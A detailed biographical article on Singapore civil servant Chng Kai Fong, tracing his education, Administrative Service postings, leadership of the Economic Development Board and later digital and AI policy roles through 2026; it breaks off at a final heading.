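# The career of Chng Kai Fong, Singapore civil servant

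## Who is Chng Kai Fong, and how was he educated and trained?

Since 1 April 2026, Chng Kai Fong has been permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) of Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) and has held the Smart Nation and Cybersecurity portfolios in the Prime Minister's Office (PMO). From 2017 to 2021 he was managing director of the Economic Development Board (EDB), the government agency that attracts business investment to Singapore.

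He entered the public sector around 2001 with an engineering degree from Cambridge. Over the next thirteen years he spent time at two ministries, an oil company, a training college, a business school, a third ministry and the communications office of the Prime Minister's Office. This varied path is close to what the Singapore government prescribes for officials it is preparing for its top posts.

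### The Administrative Service and its ranks

The Singapore Public Service employs about 154,000 people in 16 ministries and more than 50 statutory boards, according to *Early Careers*, its recruitment page. About 86,000 work in the ministries, and only they make up the Civil Service in the strict sense. The other 68,000 or so work for statutory boards. A statutory board, such as the EDB, is a government agency with its own founding law, board and chief executive, overseen by a ministry. It is legally a separate employer and does its own hiring.

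Members of the Administrative Service, the small corps of generalist officials from which most permanent secretaries come, routinely cross that line. The Public Service Division (PSD), the part of the PMO that announces senior civil service appointments, runs the service alongside a larger scheme, the Public Service Leadership Programme. Officers on the larger scheme try at least two fields of government early on and then settle in one, while administrative officers keep moving. In *Public Service Leadership Careers*, the PSD divides government into six sectors (social, economic, infrastructure and environment, security, central administration, and information technology) and expects administrative officers to gain depth in two or three. The moves are meant to produce people who can see how one agency's policy affects another's and who can work directly with ministers. Generalists often arrive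 in a post knowing less about its subject than the staff do, and the requirement for depth in two or three sectors is presumably there to limit that.

The division may also second officers outside government, meaning lend them for a fixed time, to a private company so that they learn how businesses and markets work, or to an international organisation or a non-profit. It may also put officers on the boards of companies with government links. Chng has sat on the board of DBS, a Singapore bank, since 31 March 2021. DBS's *Additional Information on Directors Seeking Re-election* (2022) lists him as a non-independent director and discloses that his employer, the Singapore government, ultimately owns Temasek, the bank's substantial shareholder.

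This is the scheme as the division describes it today. Chng started more than twenty years ago, but his postings match it closely. In *How To Be A Miserable Public Officer*, a mock-advice letter to young officers, Chng (2024) recommended March as the best month for envy, since that is when officers receive their performance grades and the promotion list comes out.

A permanent secretary heads a ministry's staff and answers to the minister. The title also goes with portfolios inside the PMO that are smaller than a ministry, so one person can hold several at once. Chan Heng Kee, who became Head of Civil Service on the day Chng took up his present posts, holds three in the PMO, according to the Public Service Division's *Retirement and Appointment of Head of Civil Service and Permanent Secretaries Changes* (2026).

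Larger ministries often have more than one official of this rank. A second permanent secretary supports the main one. The Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2014) described the job as working with the permanent secretary on the ministry's priorities and driving its major initiatives. A permanent secretary (development) serves beside the main permanent secretary. Chng has held both ranks, of which second permanent secretary is the lower. Many people reach that rank from the post of deputy secretary, but Chng came from the EDB. The other two new second permanent secretaries in *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2021) were deputy secretaries.

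This kind of movement is ordinary. Chew Hock Yong, for example, joined the Administrative Service in 1991 and worked in the ministries of Defence, Communications, Home Affairs and Finance. He became a deputy secretary in a fifth ministry and later ran the Land Transport Authority, a statutory board. In September 2014, the Public Service Division announced his promotion to second permanent secretary in another ministry, National Development, in *Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2014).

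Gabriel Lim's path is even closer to Chng's. Lim worked in Defence, in the PSD and its Civil Service College, and in Health before becoming Principal Private Secretary to the Prime Minister (the civil servant who runs the Prime Minister's private office) in 2011. He became head of the Media Development Authority, a statutory board, in 2014, according to the Public Service Division's *Changes in Permanent Secretary appointments (22 March 2016)* (2016). Chng later held the same private office post and then also headed a statutory board.

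Some permanent secretaries take other routes. Joseph Leong, whom Chng succeeded at MDDI, joined the armed forces in 1990 and rose to rear-admiral. Foo Chi Hsia, who became second permanent secretary at MDDI on the day Chng took over, began in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 1994 and has spent most of her career there.

### Cambridge, the Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship and Stanford

Chng graduated from the University of Cambridge in 2001 with a Bachelor of Arts, with first class honours, and a Master of Engineering. DBS's *Board of Directors* gives the year for both degrees, and the bank's *Further Information on Board of Directors* listed them again in February 2026. Cambridge engineers normally take both degrees if they stay for a fourth year. He specialised in signal processing, according to the Swedish Chamber of Commerce Singapore, which published the fullest account of his early career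 for an event where he spoke as head of the EDB. Signal processing is the mathematics of extracting information from measurements such as sound, images and radio waves, and of cleaning, compressing and transmitting them. The ages that the PSD gave in September 2021 and DBS gave in February 2022 put his birth between September 1978 and February 1979, so he was about 22 when he graduated.

The PSD, DBS and the Swedish Chamber do not give his school in their biographies, and none of them mentions a government scholarship for his undergraduate degree. His move straight from Cambridge into public service does not show whether he had one, because it is equally consistent with his family or someone else paying for the degree.

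Chng was one of four people, chosen from 74 applicants, who received the Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship on 3 August 2011. The scholarship is named after Singapore's first prime minister. A citizens' committee in Tanjong Pagar, the district Lee represented in Parliament, set it up in 1991, and 32 people had won it before the 2011 group. It pays for postgraduate study in any subject, in Singapore or abroad. Under the conditions listed in the Public Service Commission's *2011 Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship* (2011), applicants must be citizens with outstanding academic records, show leadership, and be active in community service or sport. Winners do not sign a bond, the usual promise to work for the sponsor for a set number of years, but the fund expects them to contribute actively to the country.

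At the ceremony, Teo (2011), in *Opening Address by Mr Eddie Teo, Chairman, Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship Fund*, said that Chng had worked in the public sector for ten years and would study management at Stanford. He said Chng had also won two other awards for these studies, a Fulbright Scholarship, from the United States government's academic exchange programme, and the Administrative Service Postgraduate Scholarship. The second award is the earliest dated evidence that Chng belonged to the Administrative Service, since his official biographies do not give the year he joined.

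Teo said nothing about what Chng had done in those ten years, which must include two that he spent at Shell. He was more specific about the other three, mentioning Delphia Lim's free legal advice at a Law Society clinic, Hoe Wee Meng's research into teaching methods at the Ministry of Education, and Tan Ken Jin's decision to leave a leadership programme and return to the classroom. The speech is therefore good evidence for the length of Chng's service and for his three awards, but almost none for the quality or content of his work.

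The Stanford course was a one-year Master of Science in Management at the Graduate School of Business, under the Sloan programme for people in mid-career. Chng took it from August 2011 to July 2012, according to DBS. Gabriel Lim had preceded him here too, winning the Lee Kuan Yew Scholarship in 2009 for the same degree, as Human Resources Online reported in *Gabriel Lim announced as MDA's new chief executive officer*. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that the government saw the course as useful preparation for officials on this track.

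### Posts before September 2014

Only some of Chng's early posts have dates, but their order is easier to establish. The PSD lists the then Ministry of Information, Communications and the Arts, the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Civil Service College, the Ministry of Trade and Industry, and the PMO's Communications Group. The Swedish Chamber and DBS list the posts in reverse order, as does *Chng Kai Fong*, from the sustainability conference Ecosperity, though DBS and Ecosperity leave out the Communications Group. None of them calls the list chronological, but the sequence is probably right because it agrees with every available date.

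On that reading, he began in the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Arts, which dealt with media and telecommunications policy, the government's public information and the arts. It later became the Ministry of Communications and Information and then, in July 2024, MDDI, so he now heads the successor of the ministry where he started. He then moved to the Ministry of Home Affairs, which oversees the police, immigration control, prisons and civil defence. None of the biographies gives his titles or duties in these two ministries. The two postings must share the years between 2001 and 2008, the least documented period of his career.

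From 2008 to 2010 the Public Service seconded him to Shell, where, according to the Swedish Chamber, he was a senior management consultant in the Downstream Strategy Division. Downstream business consists of refining crude oil and selling fuels, lubricants and chemicals. The PSD names his host as Shell Eastern Petroleum, a Shell company in Singapore. DBS describes the secondment as part of the Public Service's development programme, and the Administrative Service still offers such company postings. His specific work at Shell is not public. Two years at a multinational were plainly relevant to his later job running the EDB, which courts multinational investors, although the secondment may not have been arranged with that job in mind. In February 2022 DBS listed him as a member of an advisory board on new energies at Shell Gas & Power Development. He may owe that seat as much to his years at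 the EDB as to the secondment.

He was also director of the Institute of Public Sector Leadership, part of the Civil Service College, the government's training school for its own officials. The institute runs courses for public sector leaders, and the college's *Organisational Structure* now describes its task as building a supply of future leaders through "milestone programmes" on leadership, governance and the ethos of public service. Administrative officers take such courses as they rise, so Chng was in effect running part of the training for his own corps. He most likely held the post in the year or so between Shell and Stanford. DBS's list of his jobs, which goes back to August 2011, includes no Civil Service College post, but this supports that timing only weakly because the list omits at least one other post he certainly held.

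In July 2012, straight after Stanford, Chng became Director of Resource Industry at the Ministry of Trade and Industry, where he stayed until May 2013. According to the Swedish Chamber, he coordinated the government's efforts to raise productivity, which is the amount an economy produces for each worker or each hour of work. Productivity matters to a small country with little land and a limited workforce, because growth that depends on adding more of either soon runs out. The ministry's *People at MTI* describes its present Industry Cluster, probably the nearest current equivalent of Chng's old unit, as working with statutory boards on productivity, support for companies and the easing of "resource constraints". His biographers do not credit him with any change in the national productivity figures, and eleven months in a coordinating job is too short a time to justify doing so.

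His last post before the private office was Director of the Communications Group in the PMO. He oversaw strategic communications and coordinated communications strategy across government agencies so that ministries explaining related policies did not contradict one another or compete for attention.

Sources disagree on when Chng became Principal Private Secretary to the Prime Minister, Lee Hsien Loong. DBS gives June 2013. The Swedish Chamber gives 1 September 2014, and the PSD and the career note printed with Chng's own letter both give 2014. Human Resources Online also still described Gabriel Lim as Principal Private Secretary when it reported Lim's move to the Media Development Authority, which took effect in November 2014. The later date is almost certainly correct. DBS's form omits the Communications Group, and the simplest explanation is that it lists all of Chng's time in the PMO under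 his final title there. If so, he ran the Communications Group from June 2013 until the end of August 2014, then became Principal Private Secretary.

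## What did he do as the Prime Minister's private secretary and as head of the EDB?

Chng ran the private office of Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong from 1 September 2014 to 30 September 2017. The next day he became managing director of the EDB, where he stayed until 3 October 2021. Almost nothing is public about his own work in the private office. There are yearly results, press briefings and interviews from his time at the EDB, but most of that material is about the agency rather than Chng himself.

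### Principal Private Secretary

The Principal Private Secretary (PPS) is as senior as a deputy secretary, according to Tan and Tan in *Step aside Swee Keat, Lawrence & Boon Wan, meet our potential new PM*, an article from the run-up to the 2015 general election. The clearest description of the duties dates from when Chng's predecessor, Gabriel Lim, left the post. Marketing-Interactive's *MDA appoints new chief executive officer* lists them as coordinating policy changes, managing issues between agencies, and strategic communications. No single ministry can settle issues between agencies, for instance when one ministry wants a policy and another would have to pay for it. Chng already knew strategic communications from the PMO's Communications Group.

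Several holders of the post later became ministers. Lawrence Wong, who became prime minister in May 2024, was Lee Hsien Loong's principal private secretary from 2005 to 2008. Ong Ye Kung worked for Lee from 2003 to 2005, according to SEAMEO, the organisation of Southeast Asian education ministers. Khaw Boon Wan held the post under Lee's predecessor, Goh Chok Tong, and Heng Swee Keat held it under Lee Kuan Yew, who was by then Senior Minister.

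A common next step is to run a statutory board, as Lim and Chng both did. Wong went to the Energy Market Authority, and so did Chee Hong Tat, another of Lee Kuan Yew's secretaries. Jermaine Loy, who was Lee Hsien Loong's PPS after Lee had become Senior Minister, took over the EDB in March 2025. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI), which oversees the EDB, announced the move in *New Managing Director at the Singapore Economic Development Board* (2024).

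Lee Kuan Yew's death and a general election both fell in 2015, during Chng's three years as private secretary, but his official biographies give only his title and dates, without linking him to any decision, dispute or speech. This is normal for a job that consists largely of confidential advice, but it means we can't fairly judge how well he did it. But he stayed about as long as Wong and Lim had, and he left for a bigger post.

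### How the EDB works and who runs it

The *Economic Development Board Act 1961* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1961) established the EDB to stimulate economic growth. The board's functions include drawing up investment policies and incentives and encouraging important companies to set up their international headquarters in Singapore.

EDB officers keep in touch with companies over years, supply information, introduce partners and help them obtain government grants and tax reductions. In MTI's *Written reply to PQ on fixed asset investments in 2019* (2020), then-minister Chan Chun Sing said that a company receives grant money only if it has spent its own, and that a tax reduction is worth nothing to a company without profits. Companies must also provide something in return, such as jobs, local hiring or a certain amount of investment, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on effectiveness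 of tax incentives* (2026). If a company breaks the terms or gave false information in its application, the Act lets the EDB demand its money back at once.

Chng led the EDB alongside a chairman. Under the Act, the minister appoints a chairperson and 5 to 15 other members to the board, which can delegate its powers to a chief executive, called the managing director at the EDB. Legally, the chairman leads the board and the managing director runs the agency under it.

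The line between chairman and managing director was probably less sharp in practice. Beh Swan Gin, chairman throughout Chng's term, had joined the EDB in 1992 and became its managing director in 2008, according to EDB (2023). Chng's biographies list no earlier post there. Beh was also the one quoted in the EDB's annual results, and he answered reporters' questions about them. Singapore Government Directory's *EDB Senior Management* still lists the chairman, now Png Cheong Boon, in the agency's management alongside the managing director. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Beh or Chng was behind a given strategy.

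### Investment commitments from 2018 to 2021

The EDB measures its results mainly by commitments, which are companies' promises to carry out projects. It counts the full amount in the year a company makes the promise, although companies usually spend the money over several years. Fixed asset investment is what companies will spend on buildings, machinery and other equipment. Total business expenditure is what they will add to their yearly running costs, such as wages and rent. The job figures are estimates of how many jobs the projects will create once they are complete.

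| | Fixed asset investment (S$ billion) | Total business expenditure a year (S$ billion) | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDB's goal | 8–10 | 5–7 | 16,000–18,000 |
| 2017 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 22,500 |
| 2018 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 17,400 |
| 2019 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 32,814 |
| 2020 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 19,352 |
| 2021 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 17,376 |

Chng led the EDB from October 2017 through September 2021. The EDB's target ranges began as forecasts for each year. In January 2020 it kept the same ranges but made them medium- to long-term goals. Chan supported the change because he expected yearly totals to swing more.

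In 2018, Chng's first full year, fixed asset investment reached S$10.9 billion. EDB (2019) described the result as within its forecast range, though it was slightly above the top of that range. Investment was 16 per cent higher than in 2017, but expected jobs were 23 per cent lower.

Both figures jumped in 2019. EDB (2020) attributed the large manufacturing projects to semiconductor, energy and chemical companies, and a few of these projects were very big. Linde, an industrial gas company, committed S$1.9 billion, an eighth of the year's total, and the chipmaker Micron made a multibillion-dollar investment (Choo, 2020, *Big jump in investments in 2019 set to create 32,000 jobs*). If a company of that size signs in January instead of December, the earlier year's total looks much worse and the later year's much better.

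The S$17.2 billion for 2020 was the highest in a decade, according to Malay Mail (2021). EDB (2021) compared it with United Nations figures showing that foreign direct investment worldwide fell by 49 per cent in the first half of that year. The comparison slightly favours Singapore because the EDB figure covers promised investment, while the United Nations figures cover investment flows.

The 2020 commitments are better evidence of the EDB's work in 2019 and earlier than of how it coped with Covid-19. Chan (2020) said in *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at EDB Society's 30th Anniversary Commemoration* that more than S$13 billion of them came in the first four months, so the other eight months brought in little more than S$4 billion at most. In January, before the pandemic took hold, Chng had told reporters that 2020 would beat the forecast because of projects already in the pipeline.

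The 2020 projects were also expected to create far fewer jobs than the 2019 projects, even though they were worth more. Chan (2021), in *Speech by Minister Chan Chun Sing at the MTI media interview*, put the number at more than 19,000 over five years. That is about 1,100 jobs for each S$1 billion invested, compared with about 2,200 the year before. Chan told reporters that investment and job numbers would move together less closely in future, and that better-paid jobs mattered more.

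Commitments fell by 31 per cent in 2021, the first decline in five years, according to Business Standard's *Business investment into Singapore dropped by a whopping 31% in 2021* (2022). At S$11.8 billion, they were still above the goal. EDB (2022) reported that semiconductor and biotechnology firms accounted for more than half. Beh called the 2020 figures exceptional and warned against reading a trend into one year's change, Malay Mail (2022) reported. The same caution applies to the rise in 2019.

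The EDB reported drawing a record S$22.5 billion the year after Chng left, about two-thirds of it from electronics. Large projects take a long time to arrange, so some of that investment probably originated in his term, just as some of the 2018 result must have originated in his predecessor's. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on extent that Fixed Asset Investment* (2026) gives the 2025 total as S$14.2 billion. Totals above S$10 billion have become usual under successive managing directors, so beating the old range is weak evidence of any one person's skill.

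It is also unclear how much of the promised money companies had spent. In May 2021 Ang Wei Neng, a member of parliament, asked how much of the past five years' investment had materialised. Chan answered in MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Foreign Domestic Investment in Singapore* (2021) that every company had started its project as planned and that the projects would create an estimated 112,100 jobs when complete. He did not give the amount spent or the number of jobs that already existed.

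Another member, Walter Theseira, had asked what the incentives cost in 2019, how many of that year's jobs were a net gain rather than replacements for jobs elsewhere, and how much companies would have invested without help. Chan replied that the incentives were worth a fraction of the investment and that the jobs were new and tied to new or expanding projects. He thought it "not meaningful" to guess what would have happened without the incentives. That last answer is hard to accept in full, because although any estimate would be rough, without one nobody outside the government can tell how much of the S$15.2 billion the EDB won and how much would have come anyway.

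### What he said in public

Much of what Chng said as managing director made the case for investing in Singapore, as his job required. At the January 2020 briefing he gave three reasons for the previous year's surge: access to a growing Asia, trust in Singapore's stability, and the sophistication of its economy. On jobs, he said the EDB could easily limit itself to attracting the highest-paid work but chose not to, because "not everyone is a programmer". He wanted jobs at different levels and in many industries, so that the economy could cope when one industry declined.

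Later that year he said that the pandemic would not significantly affect projects companies had already committed to, and that these remained on track for the next three to five years. He argued in EDB's *MNCs stick to growth plans in Singapore amid pandemic* that the companies' reasons for choosing Singapore had not changed. Chan's answer to Ang the following May gives him only limited support, because projects that had started might still not be finished.

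One reason Chng gave was the network of suppliers in Singapore and the region. He said less about the larger worry over supply chains, that companies would move production back to their home countries. Chan addressed that worry in January 2021, saying that governments were pressing companies to do so and that Singapore should build up specialised industries that others could not easily bypass.

In an undated interview with The Worldfolio, Chng talked about technology more than any other subject. He said Singapore was running up against limits on land, labour and carbon, and that digital industries suited it because they need little land or labour. His main example was cars. Singapore once had a Ford assembly plant, but since then car making has needed too much land to make sense there. Chng thought autonomous vehicles might change that, since Singapore already had semiconductor production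 and several companies writing the software. His other example was healthcare. He believed the country's clean electronic medical records would let developers test AI models quickly. He expected economic integration in Southeast Asia to be slow because every country, including Singapore, has domestic concerns.

The EDB pursued some of this, making mobility, including autonomous vehicles, one of its priorities for 2019. When Chng left, MTI credited the agency with good progress in mobility, food technology and alternative proteins, but gave no figures for any of them.

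Chng also told a technology conference in 2020 that the year had strained his mental health, a rare disclosure for a senior Singapore official, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘It’s OK not to be OK’*.

### Outside boards and the handover

By March 2021 Chng also held many other positions, some of them closely related to his main job. He was a director of EDB Investments and EDBI, two investment companies linked to the agency, and of a foundation for joint industrial research with Israel. He was also on the board of the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), the government's research agency. Less closely related to his job, he had roles at the Singapore Symphonia Company, which runs the national orchestra, on the board of trustees of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and on advisory boards at Singapore Management University's business school and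 at Shell. DBS's *Change* (2021), the stock exchange filing for his appointment to the bank's board, lists these positions.

Chng's DBS directorship was his first at a listed company, and the bank undertook to send him for the training that the exchange requires. He joined its audit and nominating committees on 31 March 2021, as three long-serving directors left. Peter Seah, the chairman, said in DBS (2021) that Chng would bring insights from the public sector. DBS later added him to its sustainability committee. The bank answered "Nil" in the filing to a question about relationships with its substantial shareholders, presumably because Chng's tie was to the government and not to Temasek itself.

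The filing also lists him as a director at the Civil Service College from October 2009 to July 2011, which confirms that he went there between Shell and Stanford. It gives his unit as the Institute of Policy Development, not the Institute of Public Sector Leadership.

On 4 August 2021, MTI announced his departure in *New Managing Director at the Singapore Economic Development Board*. The ministry credited him with a "pivotal role" in shaping the EDB's response to new technology, global tax reform, climate change and the pandemic, and with promoting staff development and the agency's use of digital tools. Farewell notices are usually generous, and the ministry did not describe any particular decision he made.

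It also gives totals for his three full years: S$43.3 billion in fixed asset investment, S$22 billion in total business expenditure and 67,614 expected jobs. The first two match the sums of the EDB's annual figures, but the jobs total is 1,952 lower, and MTI did not explain the difference.

Gabriel Lim, by then the ministry's permanent secretary, thanked him in the same notice. Jacqueline Poh joined the EDB as managing director-designate on 1 September 2021 and took over on 4 October. She had been a deputy secretary in the PMO and, before that, the first head of the Government Technology Agency. Chng left the EDB and A*STAR boards on 3 October and returned to the EDB as deputy chairman in 2026.

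## Which digital posts has he held since 2021, and what do they cover?

Chng moved from the EDB to digital policy on 4 October 2021 and has worked in it since. His posts cover three portfolios: MDDI, formerly the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI); Smart Nation; and cybersecurity. Smart Nation is the government's programme for using technology in public services and everyday life. When he arrived, the Smart Nation and Digital Government Group (SNDGG), the PMO body that led government technology policy, was responsible for it. His cybersecurity post is also in the PMO.

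In the table, PS stands for permanent secretary.

| From | MCI, later MDDI | SNDGG, later Smart Nation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2021 | None | Second PS | None |
| 1 April 2022 | Second PS | Second PS | Second PS |
| 1 May 2023 | PS (Development) | PS (Development) | PS (Development) |
| 1 October 2023 | PS (Development) | None | PS (Development) |
| 1 November 2023 | PS (Information and Development) | None | PS (Development) |
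| 8 July 2024 | Same title, in the renamed ministry | None | PS (Development) |
| 1 October 2025 | PS (Development) | PS (Development) | PS (Development) |
| 1 April 2026 | PS | PS | PS |

The Public Service Division (PSD) announced each change in advance, but the short career notes in its announcements don't always agree. In July 2023 the PSD dated all three of his second permanent secretary posts to 2021, but two of them began on 1 April 2022, according to its *Permanent Secretary Retirements and Appointments* (2022). The PSD's March 2026 career note leaves out the two years when he had no Smart Nation post.

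He appears to have kept the cybersecurity post throughout, though the evidence is less clear. The Public Service Division announced in May 2024 that he would continue in it, and later career notes mention him giving up the SNDGG post but not this one. The division's August 2025 announcement that he would become permanent secretary (Development)(Smart Nation)(Cybersecurity) gave only the ministry post as his existing job, as if cybersecurity were new to him. That title most likely combined the cybersecurity post he already had with the Smart Nation post he was taking over.

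### The Smart Nation and Digital Government Group

Ng Chee Khern had run SNDGG since 2017 and stayed for Chng's first six months there. Its best-known services already existed by then. According to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2025), Ng led the government's work on Singpass, the digital identity that residents use to log in to government services, and on Myinfo, which fills in forms with personal data the government already holds. Digital payments also grew under Ng, helped by a standard QR code for shops. Ng also established a National AI Office and the first national AI strategy, so AI policy was part of the group's work before Chng arrived.

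The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which the government formed in 2016 by restructuring an older technology authority, did much of the engineering. In 2018 OpenGov Asia described the agency's job as supplying technology across the public sector and building the skills to deliver digital services. Jacqueline Poh, Chng's successor at the EDB, had worked in this area of government, so the two in effect swapped fields.

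SNDGG's work moved to the ministry gradually, starting with its leadership. Until April 2022, Ng headed SNDGG while Yong Ying-I headed MCI and the cybersecurity portfolio. Yong then retired, Ng left for the Ministry of Manpower, and Joseph Leong took over all three portfolios, with Chng as his second in each. In July 2024, the ministry took its present name and the PSD shortened the SNDGG titles to "Smart Nation". The work that moved includes AI Singapore, the national AI research and training programme. The ministry now lists itself as one of the bodies behind the programme, a role the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office used to fill.

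Augustin Lee took over the Smart Nation portfolio from Chng in October 2023 and still held it when the names changed. Chng was a senior official in the ministry that absorbed the work, and he got the portfolio back two years after handing it over, when Lee moved to the Ministry of Trade and Industry.

### Four years alongside Joseph Leong

In 2022, Chng succeeded Leong as second permanent secretary for communications and for cybersecurity, posts Leong had held since 2019, when Leong moved up. Chng spent four years as the ministry's second permanent secretary before heading it. Gabriel Lim, who headed the ministry from 2017 to 2019, had spent about a year in that role first.

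His change of rank in May 2023 was probably routine. The Public Service Division re-designated him on the same day as Lim Wan Yong and Teoh Zsin Woon, who had become second permanent secretaries with him in 2021. The three worked on quite different subjects, so the shared date suggests that the change reflected their length of service rather than a recently completed project.

The notices give titles and dates but not duties, so how Leong and Chng divided the work must mostly be inferred. Leong was the senior of the two throughout. In October 2023 the Public Service Division announced that "Information" would join "Development" in Chng's ministry title. "Information" here probably refers to the media and the government's communication with the public, which would have suited Chng as a former director of the PMO's Communications Group. Lee handled Smart Nation, so from then until September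 2025 Chng was apparently responsible for information, cybersecurity and the unspecified duties under "Development".

That arrangement changed in two steps. On 1 August 2025 the Public Service Division announced that Chng would take Smart Nation back from Lee, and gave no sign that he would lose the information post. Four weeks later, its *New Permanent Secretary Appointment and Changes In Permanent Secretary Appointments* (2025) announced that "Information and Development" would go to Tan Chye Hee, a former director of the Internal Security Department, and that Chng would become permanent secretary (Development). For six months the ministry therefore had two officials with "Development" in their titles, so the word can't precisely describe either one's responsibilities.

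The October 2025 change also gave Chng a post in all three of Leong's portfolios again, half a year before he succeeded Leong. It may have been meant to prepare him for the succession, but it also filled a gap Lee had left.

### What he has run since April 2026

Chng took over all three of Leong's posts when Leong moved to the Ministry of Defence on 1 April 2026. In all three, Chng answers to Josephine Teo. She has headed the digital development ministry since May 2021 and has been minister-in-charge of cybersecurity and the Smart Nation Group since 23 May 2025, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo*. The Prime Minister's Office's *Mrs Josephine TEO* describes her work as digital development, public communications and engagement, Smart Nation strategy and cybersecurity, which broadly describes Chng's work too.

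The Ministry of Digital Development and Information listed four main tasks in its plans for 2026: helping companies and workers use AI, defending the country against cyberattacks, making the internet safer for residents, and building digital government. It had also introduced a governance framework for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

Agencies with their own chief executives do much of the detailed work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), for example, is working with professional bodies on AI training, starting with accountants and lawyers. Gwenda Fong, who had been a deputy secretary at MDDI, became chief executive-designate of the Cyber Security Agency on the day Chng took over the ministry. She soon succeeded David Koh, who retired on 1 July after 42 years of public service, according to AsiaOne's *Gwenda Fong to take over as new Cyber Security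 Agency of Singapore* (2026).

Chng now has two second permanent secretaries. Foo Chi Hsia, a diplomat who had worked in the field as head of IMDA's international group from 2020, covers digital development and Smart Nation. Wong Kang Jet, previously chief executive of the National Environment Agency, became second permanent secretary for information and for cybersecurity on 1 June, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2026). Tan had kept the information post for Chng's first two months before leaving to head the Ministry of Home Affairs.

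The split is clearer on paper than the one between Chng and Leong, because Foo's and Wong's titles don't overlap. Both also work outside MDDI, Foo as a second permanent secretary at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Wong as one at Home Affairs. Wong's combination makes practical sense because Home Affairs deals with scams and foreign interference, which often take place online. Foo's may help with digital diplomacy, which MCI was already building up under Yong.

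Very little of the ministry's work since 2021 is credited to Chng by name, which is normal for a serving official. The PSD tends to list permanent secretaries' achievements when they retire, as it did for Ng and Yong, and Chng was only 47 when he became head of the ministry. For now, the appointment notices list his responsibilities but not which policies he proposed, changed or opposed.

### Deputy chairman of the EDB

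Chng's most specific public assignment comes from outside his own ministry. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Board changes at the Singapore Economic Development Board, Energy Market Authority* (2026), dated 31 March, announced that he would join the board of the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) as deputy chairman from 1 April. Both the trade ministry and the EDB said his role was "to coordinate Singapore's AI efforts". The other new member, Jiang Tianyi, who runs the software company AvePoint, had no stated task.

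He now helps to direct the EDB from its board and no longer runs it. The post's stated purpose is wider than its powers, because "Singapore's AI efforts" include research, regulation, training and government services, and a deputy chairman of the EDB has no authority over most of these. Chng's authority over AI policy comes mainly from his position at MDDI, subject to his minister. The EDB seat probably helps align investment promotion with the rest of that work, by giving the official who oversees digital policy a say in which companies and projects the EDB pursues.

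The 2026 budget gives a good reason for wanting this. It announced national AI Missions, which are programmes to transform advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare with AI. The Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1* commits the government to aligning research, regulation and investment promotion behind them, though different bodies normally handle these. Suppose a foreign company wants to develop medical AI in Singapore. The EDB can help it obtain grants and tax reductions, but the company may also need health data, computing power and a clear idea of which rules will apply. The EDB can't settle those matters alone. An official who works in both places can find out early that part of the offer is missing.

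Chng's roles may also conflict. His ministry produces guidance on AI governance and deals with online safety, while the EDB wants to attract AI companies, some of which will prefer lighter rules. The government promotes Singapore as a trusted place to develop AI, so it would probably answer that dependable rules attract investors. That may well be true of a bank or a hospital supplier, but it is less convincing for a company whose product a new rule would restrict. In such a case, Chng would have a duty to both the ministry and the EDB.

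The two sides also have different ministers. Chng answers to Josephine Teo at MDDI, but the EDB comes under the trade ministry. That ministry was due to become the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry on 1 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments* (2026). If the ministers disagreed, Chng could pass information between them and suggest a compromise, but he could not overrule either.

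### The National AI Council and the strategy update

The National AI Council can settle such disagreements. The government set up this committee of ministers in February 2026, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs it. The six other members named in the budget were Josephine Teo and the ministers then responsible for trade and industry, health, manpower, national development and transport. The council oversees the national AI strategy and commissions the AI Missions. It can also loosen regulations that stand in the missions' way and free up resources for them.

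Chng is not a member of the council but is connected to it through his ministry, MDDI, which the Ministry of Finance lists as the contact for questions about both the council and the Missions. MDDI therefore probably does much of the council's staff work, such as preparing papers and following up decisions, and Chng would be responsible for that work as permanent secretary. The trade ministry also has a large role and was due to announce details of the manufacturing Mission.

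He would have been familiar with the background of many of the council's members, since four of the original seven had been principal private secretaries to Lee Hsien Loong or Lee Kuan Yew. One of them, Jeffrey Siow, took over Lee Hsien Loong's private office from Chng in 2017 and is now the transport minister.

The government created the council while Leong still headed the ministry. The next large step, an update to the national AI strategy, came seven weeks after Chng took over. Josephine Teo announced it on 20 May 2026 at ATxSummit, a technology conference that IMDA hosts. Wong had launched the strategy's second version in December 2023, two months after Chng gave up his SNDGG post. Chng may have worked on that version during its preparation, but that work does not appear in his career notes.

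The update sets ten priorities, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026). Several of them fall squarely within Chng's combined posts:

- **Industry:** The government will run the AI Missions and also help ordinary companies to adopt AI. One target is to help 10,000 enterprises over three years move from experiments to regular use.
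- **Government:** Agencies are to make AI a routine part of their work and to look for larger improvements in areas where it could change how they serve the public.
- **Computing power:** Singapore wants more of it for AI, but also wants energy-efficient data centres and AI systems that need fewer resources.
- **Data:** Companies working on the Missions need particular datasets, which the government wants to open up without giving away private or commercially sensitive information.

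Other priorities depend more on bodies he does not control. For example, the government has committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, with support from the National Research Foundation.

The Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) has a clear interest in the update, which aims to make Singapore a more attractive place to develop and test AI. The EDB publicised it to investors together with partnerships with Google and OpenAI. Chng's deputy chairmanship seems designed for this kind of overlap, although adopting the ten priorities was a decision for ministers. Seven weeks as head of the ministry was too short a time for him to have produced the update from scratch, but he had held the Smart Nation portfolio since the previous October, so he had probably worked on the update before April.

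### His statement on AI Singapore

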